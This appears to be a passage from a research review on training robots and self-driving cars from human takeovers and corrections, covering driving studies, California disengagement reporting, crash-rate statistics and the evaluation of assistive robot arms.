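Training on the repaired logs led to success in 479 of the 587 valid scenes, compared with 442 for direct imitation and 416 for the deployed model on the same scenes. Directly imitating the raw takeover logs therefore helped overall despite their faults, but it did slightly worse than the deployed model when another car cut in, where a late reaction is especially dangerous.

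Some of the categories are small. The percentages imply that 49 scenes had both an obstacle and oncoming traffic, so successes there rose from 20 to 25, and the car still failed in almost half of those scenes. Post-optimisation's lead with oncoming traffic is a single scene.

In one scene where a pedestrian entered the car's path, the deployed model braked at only about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 m/s², slowed almost to a stop and then drove on.

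### Which parts of the method mattered

Ren and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time. The full method's success rate ranges from 81.39% to 81.60% because the number of valid scenes varied slightly between these tests.

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.48% |
| No random variations of the model's plans | 73.23% |
| Five variations of each plan instead of three | 78.62% |
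| Only one shifted correction (0.5 s) | 75.25% |
| Three shifted corrections (up to 1.5 s) | 75.93% |

Nearly all the benefit of shifting came from adding the 2-second and 2.5-second versions. This suggests that the right moment to act was often at least 2 seconds before the driver acted, although the scorer chose among many candidates and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. Adding more candidates didn't always help, possibly because an imperfect scorer then has more chances to choose a bad path.

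The scorer does not reliably choose the best candidate. On recordings of expert driving without takeovers, its choice was off by an average of 1.56 metres over 6 seconds, compared with 0.33 metres for the best candidate on the list and 5 metres for a random choice.

Driving success was 77.16% without the penalty for paths that led to a takeover. It was 76.31% when the scorer instead learned from pairs in which the recorded path counted as better than the model's plan. That scorer replaced the fewest targets because it was trained to treat the human's late corrections as good examples.

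The two conditions for replacing a target also helped. When the researchers dropped them and accepted any higher-scoring candidate during automated driving, the share of replaced targets in the window rose to 77.87% and success fell to 79.36%.

### What the simulation leaves out

The other road users in these tests followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. If the new model brakes earlier than the driver did, a car behind may run into it even though a real driver would have slowed down. If the model pulls out at a junction, nobody gives way. The success rates could therefore be too low or too high.

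All the test scenes also came from takeovers, so the test measures how the new model handles difficult situations but not whether its ordinary driving got worse. Leaving the targets for ordinary driving unchanged should reduce that risk. The model uses lidar, so the results may not carry over to a car with only cameras, which may detect an obstacle later and have less time for an early correction. Ren and colleagues report no road test, so we don't know how many takeovers the new model would prevent.

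### Takeovers by a program in a simulator

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of unreliable drivers by replacing the driver with a program called PDM-Lite in the simulator CARLA. PDM-Lite reads the exact positions of all road users from the simulator. It takes over for 2 seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the driving model's by more than a set amount.

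TakeAD then trains a camera-based model in two stages. Imitation comes first, using the takeovers together with the original demonstrations. Preference learning follows, with the program's action as the better half of each pair and the model's as the worse:

loss = −log σ(β log π(program's action) − β log π(model's action) − γ) + log σ(−γ)

The symbols π and σ mean the same as in predictive preference learning, and β and γ are both 0.1. If the model assigns a probability of 20% to the program's action, braking, and 60% to its own choice, driving on, the loss is about 0.06. The loss falls to zero once braking is the model's most likely action, so training doesn't keep raising the probability of braking after the model has learned the correction.

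On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA, TakeAD raised the driving score from 61.82 to 71.39 and the success rate, the share of routes completed on time without violations, from 25.35% to 40.83%. After one round, the success rate was 34.88% with both stages, compared with 29.82% for imitation alone and 33.18% for preference learning alone. Improvement stopped after four rounds. The model could detect traffic lights but not tell their colour, and more takeovers could not correct this.

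Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, used the same program to train TakeVLA, a model that writes a short description of what to do and why before it plans its path. This let them train on the second before each takeover. Nobody had recorded a better action for that second, but the reason for the takeover was known, so the software could supply a description, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. Training on the descriptions alone also affects the path, because the model bases its path on what it has written.

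TakeVLA then trains by reinforcement learning in simplified 2-second reconstructions of the takeovers. The model generates eight descriptions for each scene, and training makes those with above-average results more likely. A result is better when the car stays close to the program's path, and much worse if the car hits something.

After three rounds, the driving score had risen from 84.79 to 89.72 and the success rate from 64.84% to 73.73%. The average time to collision with road users ahead grew by 11.76%, so the car kept a larger safety margin. In tests after the first round, the sentences for the last second before each takeover increased this time from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, more than any other part of the method did. TakeVLA finished with a higher score than TakeAD, but it also started from a much stronger model, so the final scores alone don't show which method is better.

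Gao and colleagues also varied the share of takeover data in imitation training. Performance peaked at 20% and was lowest with takeover data alone. Sirius did best when interventions made up half of its weighted data, so the best share evidently depends on the task and model. Both models still needed plenty of ordinary driving or robot data.

PDM-Lite has complete information about the scene and, unlike a human driver, doesn't act out of impatience. TakeAD can therefore assume that the action after a takeover is better than the model's, but this assumption is much less reliable when humans take over. When Ren and colleagues trained their scorer on similar pairs of actions from real takeovers, it did worse than when they used their own penalty. TakeAD trains the driving model directly instead of a scorer, so their result doesn't test TakeAD itself.

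*CoReVLA* (2025) comes closer to real driving by placing people in a simulator with images projected around them. Ren and colleagues confirm that its takeovers came from human drivers. These drivers could react late or needlessly, as on the road, but a crash would not hurt them.

### Building new scenes from real takeovers

A takeover shows only one version of a dangerous situation. DTCCL, the method for buses, creates more versions of each real disengagement by changing the scene just before it. In the safe versions, it moves the bus slightly or removes road users who don't affect the bus. In the unsafe versions, it might insert a braking vehicle ahead or push the bus towards a collision.

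The planner turns each scene into a list of numbers, and training brings the list for the original scene closer to that of the safe version than to that of the unsafe one:

loss = −log [exp(S₊ / τ) / (exp(S₊ / τ) + exp(S₋ / τ))]

S₊ is the cosine similarity between the original scene and its safe version, S₋ is the similarity between the original and its unsafe version, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the difference between the two similarities affects the loss. If S₊ = 0.8, S₋ = 0.6 and τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.13, and it rises to 0.69 if the two similarities are equal. The planner also learns to copy the safety driver's corrections in the original and safe scenes, but not in the unsafe ones, where those corrections no longer make sense.

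Yang and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on more than 2,500 past disengagements. Retraining raised its overall score for safety, comfort and progress from 44.56 to 69.66, compared with 51.53 for direct imitation. They report a gain of 48.6%, but the scores work out to a gain of 56% over the original planner and 35% over direct imitation. Adding safe versions without the comparison brought no improvement over direct imitation. The approach suits buses because they return to the same difficult junctions every day.

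Ren and colleagues describe DRARL, a method that works out the likely reason for a real disengagement, generates similar scenes in a simulator, and trains the model on those scenes. Diagnosing the reason helps separate needless takeovers from genuine faults, but the model may learn to handle simulated traffic that behaves differently from real traffic. They cite *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles*, by Haohan Yang and others (2026), in *Nature Communications*, as work on learning from a deployed model's own experience on the road.

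### Finding faults without a takeover

A takeover can reveal only faults that the driver notices. In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for faults directly in recordings of ordinary driving. They run the model on each recorded scene and flag the scenes where its planned path would have hit something or left the road.

*World Engine* then reconstructs the flagged scenes and generates hundreds of variations, with cars that brake, hesitate or cut in. Unlike the traffic in Ren and colleagues' tests, these cars can react to what the model does. *World Engine* trains the model in these scenes by reinforcement learning, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress and a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour. It also keeps recordings of ordinary driving in the training data so that the model doesn't lose its ability to handle ordinary driving.

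The researchers tried this on a production-scale model that had already trained on over 80,000 hours of driving. In more than 10,000 simulated scenes, the method reduced the collision rate by up to 45.5%. The model then drove about 200 km on real roads without a disengagement. That is a short test, since a car that needed a takeover every 160 km on average would still drive 200 km without one about 29% of the time.

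Engineers can use this search to find a fault before any driver has to correct it, but only if the fault fits their definition of failure. A car that misses its exit without hitting anything would pass. Navigation was the largest category of takeovers in Ren and colleagues' data, so engineers would probably find different faults in the same fleet by using takeover logs than by using this search.

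| Method | Who took over | Where | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and testers | Real roads | Recorded paths, some replaced by better-scoring ones |
| DTCCL | Bus safety drivers | Real roads | Corrections, with safe and unsafe versions of each scene |
| DRARL | Drivers | Real roads | Simulated scenes with the same likely cause |
| CoReVLA | Human drivers | Simulator | Human corrections |
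| TakeAD | A program | Simulator | Corrections and paired preferences |
| TakeVLA | A program | Simulator | Corrections, written warnings and practice |
| World Engine | Nobody | – | Generated variations of scenes where the model would fail |

### Adapting a car to one driver

The optional takeovers that spoil a fleet's training data can help a car adapt to the driver who made them. Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, built a speed control system that learns each driver's preferences at each point on a route.

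Their algorithm is based on the assumption that drivers react late and too strongly. Suppose the car slows to 60 km/h for a curve, and the driver presses the accelerator between 100 and 160 metres along the road, reaching 70 km/h. To correct for the late reaction, the algorithm extends the intervention backwards by half its length, so that it begins at 70 metres. The extension is limited to 3 seconds of driving and is shorter near sharp curves. To correct for the overreaction, the algorithm averages the car's speed and the driver's, then smooths the result. On the next drive, the car would take the curve at about 65 km/h. If the driver again accelerated to 70 km/h, the car would take it at about 67.5 km/h on the following drive. When the driver changes the cruising speed with the control lever, the algorithm uses the new setting directly.

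Forty-three regular users of driver assistance repeatedly drove a 4.5 km country road in a simulator with a moving platform, first with the standard system and then with the adaptive one. The adaptive system first learned from their last corrections to the standard system, then updated after each further drive.

| Measure | Standard | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
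| Satisfaction with the speed (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of time with an intervention active | 54.68% | 22.97% |

Forty of the 43 participants preferred the adaptive system's speeds. Part of the improvement could come from practice, because everyone used the adaptive system second. The standard system doesn't store the cruising speed a driver set earlier, so only its intervention count includes setting that speed again. Skipping this step does help the driver, but it explains much of the drop in interventions. The study lasted an hour per person, too short to show whether people would eventually stop intervening.

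Six people gave the adaptive system a lower overall rating, and several of them said they liked its speeds but didn't understand what it was doing. The display might show a limit of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier intervention. The system also learned from accidental pedal presses, and drivers found it irritating to undo the effects. Schwager and colleagues recommend learning only from interventions that a driver repeats in the same place over several drives.

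### Separating faults from taste

A fault in the driving model should be corrected in every car, but a driver's preference should only change how the model drives for that person. If half of a fleet's drivers speed up in a curve and the other half slow down, a model trained on all their takeovers may learn a speed that suits neither group.

Mistaking a fault for a preference is more dangerous. Suppose the car regularly fails to notice people at a crossing behind a parked van, and one driver always brakes there. Her personal speed profile would learn to slow down at that crossing. Her takeovers would stop and the company would lose its evidence of the fault, but her car would still miss pedestrians at other crossings, and other people's cars would still have the fault. The company should record her takeovers before the profile adapts to them, and check whether the original model would have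 failed.

Several kinds of evidence can help separate takeovers that correct a fault in the model from those that reflect a driver's preference. A fault is likely if many drivers take over at the same place, or if a replay of the model's plan ends in a collision. A preference is more likely if one driver keeps adjusting the speed on a clear road and others don't. Schwager and colleagues cite neural networks that could distinguish necessary takeovers from optional ones in the 2024 field data.

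A few corrections can change a driver's personal speed profile within a tested range, just as they can change how far away an assistive arm holds a cup. The range matters more in a car, because some drivers' preferences are unsafe or illegal. In the study, the standard system never exceeded the speed limit, but the adaptive one could learn to do so from a driver who liked to brake late for a lower limit. A driver's corrections can change how smoothly the car slows down, but they shouldn't change whether it obeys the limit, because the limit also protects other people.

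## Do fewer interventions mean a safer or more helpful machine?

A car may learn to slow down at one crossing because its driver always brakes there. She then stops taking over there, but the driving model may still miss pedestrians everywhere else. The number of interventions depends on the person as well as the policy, so it can fall even when the policy is no better.

Suppose a machine makes 10 mistakes a week. The person in charge corrects 8 of them, lets 2 pass and also steps in twice when nothing is wrong, so the log shows 10 interventions. Some months later, the log shows 6 interventions a week. The table gives five possible reasons for the drop.

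| What changed | Mistakes | Corrected | Needless interventions | Interventions reported | Mistakes left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting point) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| The policy improved | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| The routes or tasks got easier | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| The supervisor became more trusting | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| The user gave up on small corrections | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
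| The reporting rule became narrower | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The number of interventions alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. A more trusting supervisor intervenes less but leaves more than twice as many mistakes uncorrected. Easier routes bring a real improvement, but it disappears when the car returns to its old roads.

### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014 California has required companies that test automated cars on its roads to report disengagements, which occur when the system or the supervisor ends automated driving by returning control to a human. Consumer Watchdog (2026), an advocacy group, published disengagement figures for the year to November 2025, using data from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

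| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The ratios follow from the mileages and counts, but the breakdown by company comes from a group that was campaigning against Uber, Nuro's partner. The California DMV's announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), confirms only the period and the total mileage, and warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

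One reason is that the companies drive in different places. Discussing an earlier year's figures, The Robot Report pointed out that a company testing on quiet roads will have fewer problems than one testing in a busy city centre. The reports also cover only driving under a testing permit. According to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo was the only company with a deployment permit, and it drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Its test miles are a small part of its driving, and perhaps the hardest part. The Robot Report noted that Waymo, discussing its 2018 figures, argued that new territory and new skills bring more disengagements and that it deliberately looked for difficult places.

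The definition also leaves room for judgement. A test driver's takeover counted if safe operation required it, and companies report their own figures. Suppose two companies test identical cars, and each car drives 100,000 miles with 100 takeovers. One company reports all 100, which is one every 1,000 miles. The other replays them in simulation and reports only the 10 that would have ended in a crash, which is one every 10,000 miles. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because teams report different things.

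Chance doesn't explain the gap between Zoox and Waymo. If disengagements occur independently, Zoox's 20 are compatible with a long-run average of one every 39,000 to 99,000 miles, and even the low end is well above Waymo's miles per disengagement. But the gap could come from differences in the roads, the definition of a disengagement or the cars, and the ratio can't separate these causes.

Comparing a company with its own past is a little more reliable. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which could mean its software got worse. But Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the car maker Lucid, and a new vehicle or district could lower the figure. Testing across California changed too. In the year to November 2024, 12% of test miles had no safety driver, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit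 Holders* (2025). In the following year, the share was nearly half.

The full reports contained more useful information than the ratio. The California Code of Regulations required companies to describe each disengagement in plain language and state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started it, so an engineer could at least separate the faults that the car detected from those that a person had to catch.

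### What California counts now

California abolished the disengagement reports on 28 April 2026, when it adopted new regulations for autonomous vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must report instead. Monthly reports on test cars began in August, and the first quarterly reports on deployed cars were due by the end of September.

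| Report | Which cars | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Test cars | Braking at over 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds that cuts the speed by 3 m/s or more, where the limit is at least 35 mph |
| System failure | Test cars with a safety driver, some deployed cars | A person takes over because of a malfunction |
| Immobilisation | Driverless cars | The car is stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it |
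| Miles driven | All | Total distance |
| Collisions | All | Crashes, in the federal format |

These reports may no longer include any cases in which a safety driver takes over from a working system because it has chosen a bad path. Anyone who extends the old series with the new counts of system failures could therefore see a sudden improvement that is due only to the rule change.

The new measures capture some dangers that takeover counts miss. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may need no takeover, but the car behind may hit it. The Assembly's paper cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Hard braking is also ambiguous, because stopping sharply for a child is the right thing to do. Companies therefore have to report what kind of object triggered the braking.

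### The rule of three

Safety ultimately depends on rare events such as fatal crashes. If a car drives n miles without one, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its fatal crash rate:

rate ≤ 3 / n, with 95% confidence

If fatal crashes occur at a true rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record over n miles would be less than 5%. The same rule gives the 3% upper limit on HIL-SERL's failure rate after 100 perfect trials.

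American drivers have roughly one fatal crash every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's fatal crash rate is no higher, a company needs 3 × 100 million = 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Fifty test cars that each drive 200 miles a day would take 82 years to cover that distance. Ten thousand customers' cars at 30 miles a day would take less than three years, but their drivers prevent some of the crashes, so the record would reflect the safety of the car and driver together.

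Waymo's driverless cars have driven close to this distance. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, while carrying passengers or available to carry them. With no fatal crashes, the limit would be 3 / 271.3 million, or 1.1 per 100 million miles. But *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco and Arizona, although Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. If those two count, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3 and the limit rises to 2.3 per 100 million miles. A fair comparison has to count human drivers' crashes in the same way, including those that were someone else's fault.

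The rule also assumes a constant rate, but a company that learns from interventions keeps changing the policy. Strictly, the mileage count should restart from zero with each release. To count miles driven by earlier versions, the company has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is what it wanted to use the miles to prove.

The rule is even less reassuring for one assistive arm, because a year without an injury is compatible with an average of up to three injuries a year. If 100 users each had a year without an injury, a manufacturer could pool their records to lower that limit to three injuries per 100 years of use, provided that their arms and homes are similar enough.

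### Why takeovers are an early but indirect measure

Takeovers are common enough to show a difference between two versions of a policy within days. Suppose the old version needs one every 500 miles and the new version one every 1,000. Over 20,000 miles each, the team would expect 40 takeovers with the old version and 20 with the new. If both versions needed takeovers equally often, a gap that wide would arise by chance only once or twice in 100 tests. The fifty test cars could drive these miles in four days.

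A lower takeover rate predicts fewer crashes only if the takeovers that prevent crashes also become rarer. Suppose a car's supervisor takes over 100 times, 90 for comfort and 10 to prevent a crash. If a new version driven the same distance needs 40 takeovers for comfort and 15 to prevent a crash, the total falls by 45%, but the car would crash 50% more often without a supervisor. The supervisor may also catch a smaller share of mistakes as they become rarer, since people are poor at watching for rare events.

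Waymo had fewer disengagements per mile in 2025 than in 2024, according to Consumer Watchdog. But in November 2026 California's DMV banned its cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into active construction zones. *California to Waymo* (Land Line, 2026) quotes the DMV as calling this "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in all five areas where it had done so. These cars had nobody at the wheel to take over, and the old disengagement reports didn't cover deployed cars anyway.

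Injuries are a useful measure between takeovers and deaths, because they are less common than takeovers but a more direct measure of harm. Companies reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths to the federal regulator between 2021 and the Assembly's hearing in June 2026. Injury crashes can therefore show a change in safety about a hundred times sooner than deaths can, though 183 of the 218 caused only minor injuries.

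Crash totals should also be compared with the distance driven. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as its fleet grew, the Los Angeles Times found. Of the 186 reported in 2026 by early October, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped. Changes in crash or takeover counts alone don't show whether the driving policy got better or worse.

### Measuring help from an assistive robot

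Researchers usually measure an assistive arm by how often it completes a task and how long it takes. But a wheelchair user might get her drink in 40 seconds with two small pushes on the joystick, or in the same time while constantly correcting the arm. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure her effort. They can count her commands and mode changes, record how long she has to steer, and ask her to rate the mental and physical work.

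The user's sense of control matters too. Farhadi and colleagues call this agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and their outcomes, and warn that systems that often override users without a clear reason frustrate them and lose their trust. An arm that always picks the blue cup may score well on speed but leave its user feeling that she no longer decides which cup to use.

These measures can give conflicting results. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), thirty people remotely controlled two robot arms while watching a camera image. Ten had no assistance, and ten had assistance that started according to a fixed geometric rule. For the other ten, assistance started when software judged from their face, pulse and arm movements that they had been frustrated, stressed, tired or sad for a full second. The hardest task was putting test tubes in a rack.

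| Measure | No assistance | Geometric rule | Emotion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rack task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |
| Average time on the rack task | 155 s | 134 s | 140 s |
| Mental workload on the rack task (0 to 10) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Sense of control over all tasks (0 to 10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

People assisted by the geometric rule worked faster and completed slightly more of the rack task than people without assistance, but found it more mentally demanding. Those with emotion-based assistance felt most in control, although they completed the least of the rack task and were slightly less satisfied overall than the geometric-rule group. So neither better performance nor a stronger sense of control guaranteed a better experience. With ten people per group and no significance tests, the differences may be partly due to chance. The software also identified the right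 emotion only 26% of the time, so the results don't show how well emotion-based assistance would work if the software recognized emotions reliably.

Tracking continued use at home can show whether a user has stopped using a robot for harder tasks, which an hour in a laboratory can't. Suppose a user eats 21 meals a week with a robotic arm and makes three corrections at each. Six months later she uses it only for seven easy breakfasts, with one correction at each, and a carer feeds her the rest. Her corrections have fallen from 63 a week to 7, and the rate per meal has fallen by two thirds, even though the arm hasn't improved. Counting the meals she chooses to eat with it would reveal the problem. Researchers should also ask why she uses it less, because she may prefer to eat dinner with someone.

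### How strong is the research evidence?

The greatest weakness is that many of the supervisors were programs. A program doesn't get tired or distracted, and it often intervenes by the same rule that the method assumes people follow.

| Method | When the simulated supervisor stepped in | Tests with human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | When a score built from the learner's own features was too high | One expert with a small car |
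| RLIF | When a well-trained value function preferred another action | Two tasks on a real arm |
| MILE | According to MILE's own formula | One person for training, ten for timing |
| LfDI | When accumulated error passed a threshold, as LfDI assumes | Experts in a driving simulator |
| Predictive preference learning | When the predicted path led to a crash or off the road | Five students in a driving simulator |
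| TakeAD | When it predicted a collision or its steering differed too much | None |

Such tests show that a method works if its assumption about people is true. They are weak evidence for choosing between methods because they favour that method over rivals that make a different assumption. RLIF did much worse when its simulated supervisor had poorer judgement, and a real supervisor's judgement can vary during the day as they tire. Tests with real people are more convincing, and the method still beat its rivals in several of them, but most were short.

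Most also had very few supervisors, though Wu and colleagues had 40 drivers. Running more trials doesn't solve this, because a thousand trials with one operator still measure only how well the method learns from that operator. The number of trials is often small too. Each real-arm result for Sirius comes from 32 trials, and in that many trials a robot that truly succeeds 80% of the time can easily score anywhere between 66% and 94%.

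Very few participants in the studies of assistive robots needed such a robot. The others eat without one in daily life, so their patience with it is poor evidence of how patient a disabled user would be.

Replayed traffic poses a similar problem for cars. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video in which the other cars do not react to what you do. Ren and colleagues measured their gains from real takeover logs in this kind of test.

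Few studies compare methods at equal human effort. In the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's supervisor did about twice as much as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of ThriftyDAgger's lead. Human control also varied widely in the tests of predictive preference learning, but the best-performing method used the least, which strengthens the evidence for it. The PVP4Real and MILE experiments roughly matched the amount of human data, but this doesn't account for the time people spend watching.

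### A fair test

To test a car's new policy fairly, a team would compare it with the old one on the same routes in the same weeks. A computer would choose between the two at random each morning, so bad weather would affect both about equally. The safety driver wouldn't know which policy was driving, so her trust in the new one couldn't lower its takeover count. The team would decide beforehand which takeovers to count, and would record her reason for every takeover.

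The team also needs to find the mistakes she let pass. Reviewers who don't know which version was driving could check a random sample of the driving without takeovers. In a simulator, the team could stage mistakes at known moments and count how many she corrects. If she corrects 8 out of 10 there and 40 on the road, the team can estimate that about 50 mistakes happened on the road, assuming they are as easy to notice as the staged ones. The team should test dangerous scenes in a simulator where the traffic reacts to the car.

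To show that learning from interventions was worth the effort, a study should also train a third policy on ordinary demonstrations that took the same number of human hours. The hours counted for interventions have to include time spent watching the machine. If ten hours of supervision yield 20 minutes of corrections, the fair comparison is with a policy trained on what people can demonstrate in ten hours.

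An assistive arm needs a longer test, in the homes of people who would use it. Each user could alternate between an arm that learns from her corrections and one that does not, using each for a few weeks at a time in random order. After each switch, she would have some days to readjust before measurement began. Researchers would record task success, completion time, number of commands, help from carers and her sense of control. In the final month she could use either version or neither, and researchers would count the meals she eats with each.
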